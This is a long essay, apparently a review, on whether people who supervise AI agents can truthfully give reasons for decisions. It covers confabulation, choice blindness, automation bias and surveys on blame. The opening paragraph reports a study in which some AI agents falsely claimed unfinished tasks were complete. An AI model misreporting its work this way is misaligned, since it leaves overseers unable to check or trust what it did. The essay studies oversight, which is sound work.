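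Kiener and his co-authors doubt that current systems meet their requirements. They cite a 2026 study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, who tried to make working agents misbehave and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. In some cases the agents reported that a task was complete when it wasn't. A group leader who relies on such reports can't check her agenda against what the agent did. Kiener and his co-authors conclude that organisations should put off using the agents for high-risk purposes if nobody can meet the requirements.

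Their account also covers only one person supervising one or more agents. It doesn't yet extend to several people who share the supervision, or to an institution such as the doctor's hospital. Many of the hardest cases of many hands arise in these settings.

### Luck and the appearance of control

Two group leaders might write the same agenda with the same care. The students in one group happen to plan ahead, and nothing goes wrong. Those in the other group ask late, and one of them loses her supervision. It can seem unfair that only the second leader's agenda turned out to be inadequate, as though that leader were at fault for bad luck.

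*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that strict answerability prevents automation from leaving no one to answer. A leader must answer for what happens within her role however the cases turn out, though having to answer is not the same as being at fault. Luck affects whether she has a justification, an excuse or neither, and the excuse protects someone whose failure to anticipate a problem was innocent. The paper concedes that this redistributes luck without eliminating it, and holds that accepting some luck is part of having a role at all.

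The reply works against the charge that bad luck becomes blame, but is less successful if having to answer is itself a burden. On Kiener's original condition, a person is answerable for harm, so the first leader, whose students were unharmed, has nothing to answer for, while the second has to explain herself to an aggrieved student. The lorry driver is in the same situation as the second leader, and anyone who thinks he owes the family an answer has already accepted that luck can decide who owes one.

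The other objection is that this documentation could create an illusion of control. A university might collect agendas, inspection records and revision histories, satisfy its regulator, and leave the agents to carry on as before. Kiener and his co-authors answer that their requirements would make the pretence easier to spot. An agenda that gives reasons looks different from a list of boxes to tick, and someone who has looked for patterns in the agent's behaviour can describe them. The group leader also remains answerable whatever paperwork she has completed, so she can't offer it to the student as an answer. They concede that the illusion would still be possible.

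Spotting it takes someone able to look, and they acknowledge that a well-designed system can't supply that person. People affected by the agent's decisions need a recognised right to challenge them, access to the records, and time to read them. Even with all three, a student who will soon need a reference from her supervisor may decide not to ask.

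## Experiments on whether people can state their own reasons

If the student does ask, her supervisor's answer will be useful only if it gives the reasons the supervisor had when she wrote the agent's instructions. But people sometimes give a false reason for their conduct while sincerely believing it. Psychologists call this confabulation, and experimenters have been producing it in healthy people for decades. Vallor and Vierkant had such evidence in mind when they wrote that people have limited knowledge of their own minds. If confabulation is the usual case, the doctor had little moral accountability even before her hospital bought its diagnostic system.

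### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

In one experiment, interviewers posing as consumer researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who describe the experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, suspected that position mattered because shoppers usually look at everything before choosing.

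They also had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent, where the expected answer was Tide. Eight such pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. About half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, so some of their reasons may well have been correct. The experiment shows that many explanations were incomplete, but it can't show which ones.

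Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behavior by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to act that way, rather than by remembering how they reached the decision. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply know that people usually enjoy parties for that reason. If this is how people explain themselves, they should be right whenever the real influence is also a plausible one.

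Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction in an experiment. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The files differed in five ways, including whether the applicant had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. For intelligence, the readers' reports closely matched the real effects, with a correlation of 0.94. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. Other people, who had not seen a file, guessed how such facts would affect them. Their guesses were just as accurate for intelligence (0.98) and about as inaccurate for the other three qualities.

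The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each appears to compare reports and effects across just five facts. With five points, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9. Critics who reanalysed the data claimed to find clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued more generally that the 1977 results do not hold up after allowing for participants' ideas about what an experimenter expects of them. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged that shoppers might deny the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also said they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

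A shopper can also be wrong about what influenced her and still be right about her reason. Perhaps she chose the right-hand pair of stockings because it seemed better knitted, and it seemed better knitted because it came last. The pair's position explains her belief, but she never treated its position as a reason to choose it. Moral accountability requires people to know their reasons, not everything that caused their behaviour. Hidden causes still matter to the people affected. If the doctor judged a scan more severely because the previous patient's had been so clear, her patient would want to know that, even if the reason she gave him was sincere and true, though incomplete.

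### Defending a choice one did not make

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) called the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but complained that no experimental programme was continuing its work. Their group at Lund University in Sweden had developed a method that could detect when an individual gave a false reason, which the earlier comparisons between groups could not do.

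Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed immediately in 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed, they caught no more than 26 per cent. They did somewhat better when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but no better when the two faces were very different.

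The researchers called this choice blindness. Some explanations fitted only the photograph the participant was handed, as when someone who has picked a blonde woman says he liked her dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone praises a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a woman who looks solemn. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those of genuine ones.

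Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm, and that anyone who thinks a report is truthful has to argue for it. Their experiment does not establish this, because the card trick gave people false evidence about what they had chosen. If people work out their reasons by looking at the photograph in their hand and asking what they like about it, they will get a wrong answer after a swap but may often get the right one otherwise. The comparison does establish that a listener can't tell a true explanation from a false one by how confident or detailed it is. The explanations averaged fewer than 40 characters, so they are weak evidence about how people explain a decision they have thought about for days.

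Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that some participants noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to mention it. Later experiments have mostly supported the finding. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe it as replicated across various domains, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* extended it to younger people. In a supermarket, researchers secretly turned over double-ended pots of jam, so that when shoppers tasted what they thought was their favourite again and explained their preference, they were tasting the jam they had rejected. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic in food and drink, notes that the original effect is stronger with a live experimenter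 than on a computer screen. This suggests that trust in the person handing over the photograph may account for part of it.

People also make the opposite mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people very confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they had reached it by making the wrong movement. People seem to judge whether a result is their own choice partly by what they remember doing, and not only by what they wanted.

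### Moral opinions turned around

Because most people care little about which stranger's face they prefer, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the method on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about current disputes, such as whether the state should monitor email to combat terrorism. A hidden slip of paper then replaced two of the statements with their opposites but left the ratings unchanged. If a participant had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email, her form now showed strong agreement that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked her to read the statement aloud and explain her view.

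Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed opinion, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Participants noticed slightly under half of the reversals. They were more likely to notice if they had felt strongly, but they missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had marked one end of the scale. People who thought their moral convictions were generally strong were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

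The participants had some excuse. The page showed their own handwritten marks, and the experimenter restated the reversed view as theirs before asking about it. It is also easy to misread a question on a form. Most people can see both sides of a subject like surveillance, so the participants may have really accepted the arguments they gave. Hall and colleagues suggest that the results may partly reveal a flexibility that is not a bad thing when the issues are so complicated. But those arguments cannot have been the reasons for the original ratings, so they were false as explanations of them.

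Someone trying to deceive the doctor in the same way would have to change "treat" to "do not treat" in her notes and hand them back to her. If she had examined the patient, argued with a colleague and worried about the case overnight, she would very probably notice. People who miss a changed answer on a questionnaire have lost track of what they decided. This doesn't show that people who know what they decided, and took time over it, can't say why.

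A closer parallel needs no trickery. Suppose the diagnostic system drafts a report in the doctor's name and she signs it after a quick look. A week later the patient asks why she thinks he is ill. She opens the report, reads about the shadow on his lung, and explains his diagnosis fluently and in good faith. Like the people with the wrong photographs, she may be finding reasons for a decision because it appears to be her own. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments did not test professionals explaining their own work, but a signed report is at least as good evidence of a past decision as a photograph handed over by a stranger.

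### Judgments without reasons

In other experiments, people seem to hold firm moral judgments without being able to give reasons for them. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) used a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer to each other afterwards. An interviewer challenged every objection participants raised, mainly by pointing out that nobody was harmed. Many participants eventually said that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew that it was. The share who thought the siblings' behaviour acceptable rose from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent by the end, so about two-thirds still disapproved. Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgments come from quick feelings and that people look for reasons afterwards.

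Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that the participants had reasons all along and that the interviewer had refused to count them. When they asked 24 students how believable the story was, the students readily accepted that the siblings would keep the secret, but were much less inclined to believe that nothing bad would come of it. Other people object for reasons unrelated to harm, such as that there is a rule against sex between relatives or that the siblings were irresponsible. An interviewer who keeps repeating that no harm was done is in effect asking participants to drop the subject, and those who politely do so then appear to have run out of reasons.

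In their second experiment, Royzman and colleagues led participants to show all the usual signs of dumbfounding, and the participants later took back what they had said. In the third, they looked for people who had no supporting reason of any kind and found 14. Only three of the 14 disapproved of the siblings, and the researchers put the true rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

Fourteen people are too few to show that moral dumbfounding never happens. The original report was also weak evidence. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* pointed out in 2017 that it had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or been directly replicated. In two new studies, McHugh, McGann and colleagues found moral dumbfounding in 20 and 16 per cent of participants, or 32 and 24 per cent when they included people who said only something like "it's just wrong". The rate depended on the task and on what the researchers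 counted. It therefore seems likely that moral dumbfounding does happen, but to far fewer people than the original interviews suggested.

Whether people can give reasons for their judgments also depends on the circumstances. Haidt and Björklund reported in 2008 that giving people a second task made dumbfounding more common without changing their judgments, a finding that is relevant to doctors who have to explain themselves in a busy clinic. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often at a loss to justify a judgment of someone's character than a judgment of the harmless but offensive act itself.

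A dumbfounded person at least doesn't invent a reason. If the doctor says "I can't explain it, but I'm sure he is ill", her patient learns that he should ask for another opinion, whereas a confabulated reason would have satisfied him. Royzman and colleagues' criticism also applies to investigations of professionals' decisions. A nurse may say that she called for help because the patient "looked grey". If the investigator dismisses this because skin colour is not on the checklist, and she then falls silent, he may wrongly conclude that she had no reason.

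### What people gain by rationalising

These experiments all concern people's reports of their reasons, but a person can respond to a reason without being able to report it, as Huckleberry Finn did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* discusses a man who promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and drives past the shop. On one model of attention, the mind continually ranks possible objects of attention by how much they would serve the person's aims. The man's attention went to something he cared about, without any deliberation. Gardner's basic responsibility consists of two abilities, responding to reasons and explaining oneself, and the experiments mainly cast doubt on the second.

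Gardner wrote that people who rationalise their conduct afterwards, perhaps even convincing themselves, reveal "how badly they want to be responsible". The choice blindness experiments give this some support. The participants had done nothing wrong and faced no penalty, so they needed no excuse, but most gave a reason anyway. They may also have been obliging the experimenter who had questioned them. Gardner allowed that, for practical purposes, we should perhaps sometimes treat people who rationalise as the responsible agents they claim to be.

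His refusal to count invented reasons keeps the definition intact. But it also means that if neither the speaker nor the listener can reliably tell when reasons are invented, people have moral accountability less often than they think and can't be sure when they have it.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman is more positive about rationalising. In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), he argued that much of what we do comes from habit, instinct and social norms, which often contain useful information that we have never put into words. When someone invents the beliefs and desires that would have made her action sensible, she may recover some of that information and be able to use it in later reasoning. For example, an experienced doctor might call a patient back from the door without knowing why, then decide that it must have been his breathing. That may not be the real reason. But if her unease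 came from years of seeing similar patients, she may have learned to watch for something important.

The benefit of rationalising depends on whether the habit was a good one. A doctor who habitually approves whatever the software produces can also rationalise, concluding that she agreed with its reading of the scan, and this leaves her with a false belief about her own competence. Even where rationalising improves her next decision, it does not answer the patient who asked why she made this one.

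Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit suggest another reply in *The Hard Problem of Responsibility* (2015). They argue that when we tell a wrongdoer he could have done better, we both report an ability that he has in part and help him to develop it, because people become more responsive to reasons when they expect others to hold them to account. Their argument is mainly about acting on reasons, but one can extend it to stating them. A trainee whose supervisor regularly asks why she ordered a test will start to notice her reasons as she works. If so, the experiments are a poor guide to how well people could learn to explain their choices, because they tested people whom nobody had prepared to do so.

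But constant questioning might just as easily teach people to confabulate smoothly. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who reviewed the experiments on accountability in 1999, concluded that having to justify oneself improves thinking only under certain conditions. It works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares how they reached the decision, and holds views they don't know. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to defend what they have already done. The trainee will therefore benefit most if she knows the question is coming and her supervisor looks at the scan as well as listening to her.

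### How well people must know their own reasons

The doctor should be able to say which facts she thought counted in favour of her decision, and her answer should pass a check that doesn't depend on her own confidence. It would be unfair to demand that she know everything that influenced her, since no one does, with or without a machine.

The ratings of the job applicant's intelligence are probably the closest experimental parallel to the doctor's situation. People shared an idea of what should affect such a rating, and they accurately reported what had affected their own. Medical training gives doctors a much more exact idea of which findings matter, so if the doctor judged the case as she was trained to, she is likely to be right when she says that she relied on the growth of the shadow. But people who had never seen the applicant's file gave equally accurate answers, so she could also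 be reciting what any doctor would say. If tiredness or dislike of the patient had swayed her, she would probably still mention the shadow, which makes her explanation least reliable when the patient most needs a true one.

A hospital can check a radiologist's explanations the way it checks the software, by mixing pairs of scans that differ only in whether a shadow has grown into her ordinary work. If her diagnosis is the same for both scans, growth is probably not her reason, even if she sincerely says it is. This tests her general practice, but checking her reasons for a decision about one patient would require a record made at the time. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Protocol Analysis* (1984) that people can usefully report what they are thinking while they work on a task, and that later reports are more open to error. A line in the notes, written before she sees the software's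 output, would be better evidence of her reasons than anything she could say a month later.

Someone who answers for a machine can explain what it did without self-knowledge, because that explanation rests on tests that anyone can inspect. But she does need to know whether she judged the case herself or relied on the output, and if she relied on it, why. That is a modest demand, but the signed report suggests how she might fail to meet it. She should be able to tell the reasons she had at the time from the ones she found later, and be willing to say when she doesn't know.

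A reason someone finds later can still truthfully explain what they believe now. Suppose a patient asks his doctor why she *thinks* he is ill. If she looks at his scan again, sees that a shadow has grown, and now believes he is ill for that reason, she can truthfully tell him so. She cannot do the same for an operation she recommended last week. Looking again may show that the operation was a good idea, but not that this was why she recommended it.

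## Experiments and surveys on people who supervise automated systems

A doctor who looks at a scan again can truthfully say what she believes now, but a hospital that uses diagnostic software also expects her to catch the software's errors when she first sees its output. Researchers who study people in this role, called overseers, use several measures that are easy to confuse. Some ask overseers how responsible they feel. Others ask outsiders whom they hold responsible, or measure vigilance by counting how many of the system's errors the overseer catches. Moral accountability depends on a fourth measure, the accuracy of the reasons that overseers give afterwards. An overseer can feel entirely responsible and still miss errors, or can be vigilant and later give a false account of why she acted.

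### One option or six

*Don't blame me* is mainly about felt responsibility. Its 274 participants, paid volunteers from an online platform, supervised a simulated delivery drone on ten flights of 40 seconds each. Every flight ran into a problem, such as a low battery or a strong wind, and the screen then showed six possible actions. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system left all six actions open for one group, and greyed out all but four, two or one for the other groups. On the first nine flights, the action that would save the drone was always available.

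On the tenth flight, the drone crashed whatever participants did. They then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." Those with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly from one another.

The paper reports test statistics but no effect sizes. By a standard conversion, the number of options accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in participants' ranking on felt responsibility, 21 per cent on causing the crash or being able to prevent it, and 7 per cent on understanding or foreseeing it. According to the abstract, judgments of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but the results include a small difference (about 4 per cent by the same conversion), mainly between people with one option and people with six. Judgments of the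 developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

*Don't blame me* describes a dilemma between safety and responsibility. People with one option saved more drones, because on those nine flights the option was always right. But an overseer who can only accept what the machine proposes cannot prevent a crash when the proposal is wrong, and may become a scapegoat. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. *Don't blame me* suggests that designers can remove bad options as long as the overseer keeps a meaningful choice, since people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six.

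In this experiment the groups with two and four options saved no more drones than the group with six, so that compromise brought no gain in safety. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the wrong actions left open were those that people in a previous study had chosen most often. This may explain the result, since the AI had removed mistakes that few people would have made anyway. An AI that removed the more common mistakes might do better.

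Participants judged their responsibility for the last flight, on which every action failed. Those with six options could no more have saved the drone than those with one, but they felt more responsible because they had a choice and did not know that it made no difference. The researchers warn designers against "pseudo-choices" and conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, yet every choice on that flight was a pseudo-choice. People seem to feel responsible when they believe they have control, even if they don't. A hospital therefore can't show that its doctors control a diagnostic system by reporting that they feel responsible for it.

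### Following the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and to discount information that contradicts it. In *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice, either without checking other information or despite information that contradicts the advice.

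In one of these experiments, 80 students performed a simplified flying task. They kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that prompted them, but it gave no prompt for six events and the wrong instruction for six others. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

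The aid still improved performance overall, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89. But a student who always followed it would have got 88 right. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve errors and made about five new ones where it had been right, so their supervision added less than one correct response in 100.

The students thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, so excessive trust does not fully explain these errors. Some students may have found it easier to wait for a prompt than to keep watching the gauges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a larger experiment that also suggests effort matters. Its 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, and they corrected fewer of the system's errors when a correction took extra effort. Participants with a more favourable attitude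 to AI also corrected fewer, so trust has some effect.

The philosophical paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without checking readily available contrary evidence, which the paper compares to negligence. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. The distinction affects how the doctor could account for her decision. If she never opened the scan, she would show weak bias and could say only that she trusts the software. If she saw that the shadow had not grown and still accepted a positive result, she would have considered a reason against the diagnosis, and her patient could ask why she set it aside.

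Experienced doctors are also prone to automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These differences include the help from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm. An error rate of 12 in 40 may also be far higher than a hospital would accept from a real product.

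Other research suggests that experts are less vulnerable to automation bias when the task matters to them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks like those in their own work, while many of the nine tested online workers who had no stake in the answer. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. The radiologists don't fit this explanation well, since reading mammograms is their job, although no patient's treatment depended on their answers in the experiment. Working conditions also matter. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of people assessing tissue samples with AI advice, participants relied on the advice more under time pressure.

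### Expecting to give reasons

If people miss errors partly because checking takes effort, they might check more when they expect to have to justify themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again with a simulated flying task. Participants who expected to have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

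Results from professional pilots in the 1990s were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in highly automated cockpits, where they could make both kinds of error. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Both results could be right, because students seldom have to answer for what they do in an experiment. Pilots already work under regular review, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. If so, one more reminder would not make a doctor who already answers to patients and colleagues much more vigilant.

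Recent experiments mostly test influences that resemble the expectation of giving reasons. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to say they didn't know, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the advice less and answered more accurately. They also admitted ignorance more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

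A reward gives people a motive to be right without requiring them to say how they decided. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), pressure from higher stakes sometimes improved people's judgment about when to follow AI advice and sometimes made it worse.

In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) had 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university answer reasoning questions and then give a final answer. Two of the three groups consulted ChatGPT in between, and one of those two also had to complete a short reflection before the final answer. Students who only consulted ChatGPT accepted 62.4 per cent of its wrong recommendations. Those who also completed the reflection accepted 39.7 per cent, and they did not reject its advice indiscriminately. Completing a reflection is closer to giving reasons, but the students were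 not preparing to defend themselves to an audience, which mattered in the experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed.

A change in who seems accountable may also affect how carefully people check work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft. Of these managers, 23 per cent worked in organisations that list AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. The researchers then asked managers to review the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that an "AI employee" had, and a third group that a human employee had.

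On average, describing the AI as an "employee" rather than a tool made no significant difference. But it did affect managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their charts. Compared with similar managers who thought a tool had written the documents, those told it was an "AI employee" assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. They also caught 7 points fewer errors and asked for a further review 22 points more often. This pattern is consistent with felt responsibility supporting vigilance, though the label could have affected each separately. Because the effect appeared only in a subgroup, other researchers need to repeat the experiment before firms rely on it.

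A trial that comes closer to the question is under way at the Indian institution IIMB and will run until December 2027. In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, participants predict demand for a product with or without an AI tool, and the researchers vary both the participants' trust in the tool and their accountability for its errors. The results may not settle whether giving reasons helps, because people can also be held accountable for an error by being penalized for it. For now, the experiment from 2000 is the main evidence that having to justify themselves makes people check a machine.

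### Explanations from the system

Baum and colleagues hoped that explanations would help Herbert, the human resources manager in their example, to tell the system's good recommendations from its bad ones. Explanations can do this only if he checks them against something else he knows. If he accepts them because they sound plausible, they will make bad recommendations more persuasive too.

The best-known test on doctors gave little support to the hope that explanations help people notice a model's errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians, most of them doctors, to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Unaided, they were right 73 per cent of the time. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage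 points. Some also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. These images could have revealed the bias, because they highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis. Accuracy with the images was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant.

Highlighted regions are a poor kind of explanation because they show which parts of the input influenced a model's output, but not how the model interpreted them. Language models can give doctors an argument in words, but fluent reasoning evidently did not protect physicians in a randomised trial cited by *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. They showed significant automation bias with an advanced language model, even when the model was wrong.

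*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests one reason. Participants received an AI verdict with an explanation and a statement of how certain the system was, and could also use the underlying evidence. They agreed with the AI in 50 per cent of trials where they reported using the evidence, and in 64 per cent of trials where they didn't. In the trials where they didn't, they most often said they had relied on the AI's explanation (59 per cent, against 27 per cent for their own knowledge). Participants chose whether to use the evidence, so those who did may have already doubted the verdict. But in many trials, participants seem to have relied on the explanation instead of checking the evidence.

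An explanation can also persuade without adding information. In a stock-ranking experiment, Eder and colleagues (2026, *Annie, Are You Okay?*) kept the AI's recommendation the same and varied how far it tailored its argument to the participant. The AI and the participants had the same facts about the stocks. People could be sceptical of parts of an argument and still move towards its conclusion, especially if they knew little about the subject. Those who noticed that the AI was using their personal information reported feeling more influenced, but their rankings still moved. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a persuasive report has swayed her can at least tell her patient so, but she may still have reached the wrong diagnosis.

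It is harder to say whether explanations in particular make people overconfident, because the clearest recent results concern AI advice in general. They show that advice can produce false confidence without an explanation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, participants' average confidence in their assessments rose from 3.30 to 3.64 with AI support, and those who were more confident while using it also relied on it more. In the experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with access to the wrong advice were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled.

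These results don't refute Baum and colleagues' claim that explanations should give reasons a person can weigh, because a highlighted X-ray doesn't give such reasons. But the results do mean that a hospital can't assume its doctors will weigh the reasons they are given. If the software reports that a shadow has grown since last year, the doctor can compare the two scans in less than a minute. The report will improve her judgment if she does this, but may worsen it if she feels she no longer needs to.

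### Whom the public holds responsible

Surveys about accidents usually describe an invented case and ask who is to blame, so they measure onlookers' judgments rather than an overseer's own feelings. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, used cases in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine had killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made an error, respondents blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had erred, they blamed the machine less. A human supervisor may therefore be blamed for failures to which the machine contributed just as much.

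In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran two experiments, each with 200 people, using cases adapted from real American bail decisions. Respondents blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for the same decision, but gave humans more responsibility of other kinds, such as the duty to make sure things go well in future. They also expected decision-makers and advisers, whether human or AI, to justify their decisions. People can evidently separate blame from the demand for reasons, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say they should.

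How much such answers matter depends on one's theory of responsibility. Oimann and Tollon contrast two views in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*. On the first view, people are responsible because others hold them responsible under certain conditions, so evidence about whom the public blames helps to show how the concept works. On the second, responsibility depends on facts about the person, such as her knowledge and control, and public reactions are at best a guide to those facts. If most people began to hold small children morally responsible, most people would be wrong on the second view. Defenders of the first can reply that a reaction must also be fitting, so majority opinion alone does not determine who is responsible.

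Moral accountability does not fit neatly into either view. A survey cannot make the doctor able to explain the diagnosis. But the philosophers' argument for an accountability gap in her case depends on what she owes her patients, and what they want from her is some evidence of that.

In late 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 4,000 people in Britain on whether accurate decisions mattered more than explanations. Only 10 per cent said that the most accurate decision mattered more. Nearly half wanted explanations always or sometimes, even if that made decisions less accurate, and 31 per cent said that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them to the people affected.

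*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two citizens' juries in England, with 36 members in all, that heard evidence over five days. The jurors considered hypothetical cases about diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and dealing with offenders. They generally preferred accuracy to explanation in the medical cases, but thought explanation mattered as much or more in the others.

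This is a problem for anyone who treats the doctor's patient as the clearest victim of a moral accountability gap, since the public may think April, the rejected job applicant, has a stronger claim. But the jurors were choosing between two kinds of system, and could get more explanation only by accepting less accuracy. They were not saying that a doctor who could find out why the software had classified someone as ill doesn't have to. Thirty-six people also can't represent every patient, and some patients will want reasons even if most would settle for a correct diagnosis.

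People also like human involvement for reasons that have little to do with getting an explanation. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by psychologists, reports that a growing number of studies find people more comfortable with AI systems when a human takes part, but that evidence that oversight reduces the risks remains limited. A hospital could reassure patients by naming an overseer who catches few errors and can't explain any of the results.

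### Whether anyone checks the reasons

Researchers have measured felt responsibility, public blame and vigilance far more often than the accuracy of the reasons that overseers give.

| Study | Felt responsibility | Responsibility judged by others | Vigilance | Accuracy of stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't blame me* | Yes | No | Partly, through drones saved | Collected reasons but did not check them |
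| Wiles and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lima and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ren | Yes, through credit and blame | No | Yes | Compared reported with actual reliance |
| Mosier and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Compared remembered with actual cues |

In *Don't blame me*, participants wrote after every decision which information they had considered and why the other actions were less suitable. One wrote that the drone could not continue on its path because its camera had broken. The researchers used these answers as evidence that people were paying attention and could give reasons, but a plausible reason may still be false. The group with only one option would be an interesting place to test this. If someone who could select only "land" explains that she landed because of the wind, she may have judged that landing was right, or she may have pressed the only available button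 and found a reason afterwards. The researchers have published their data, so others could at least compare the reasons that the different groups gave.

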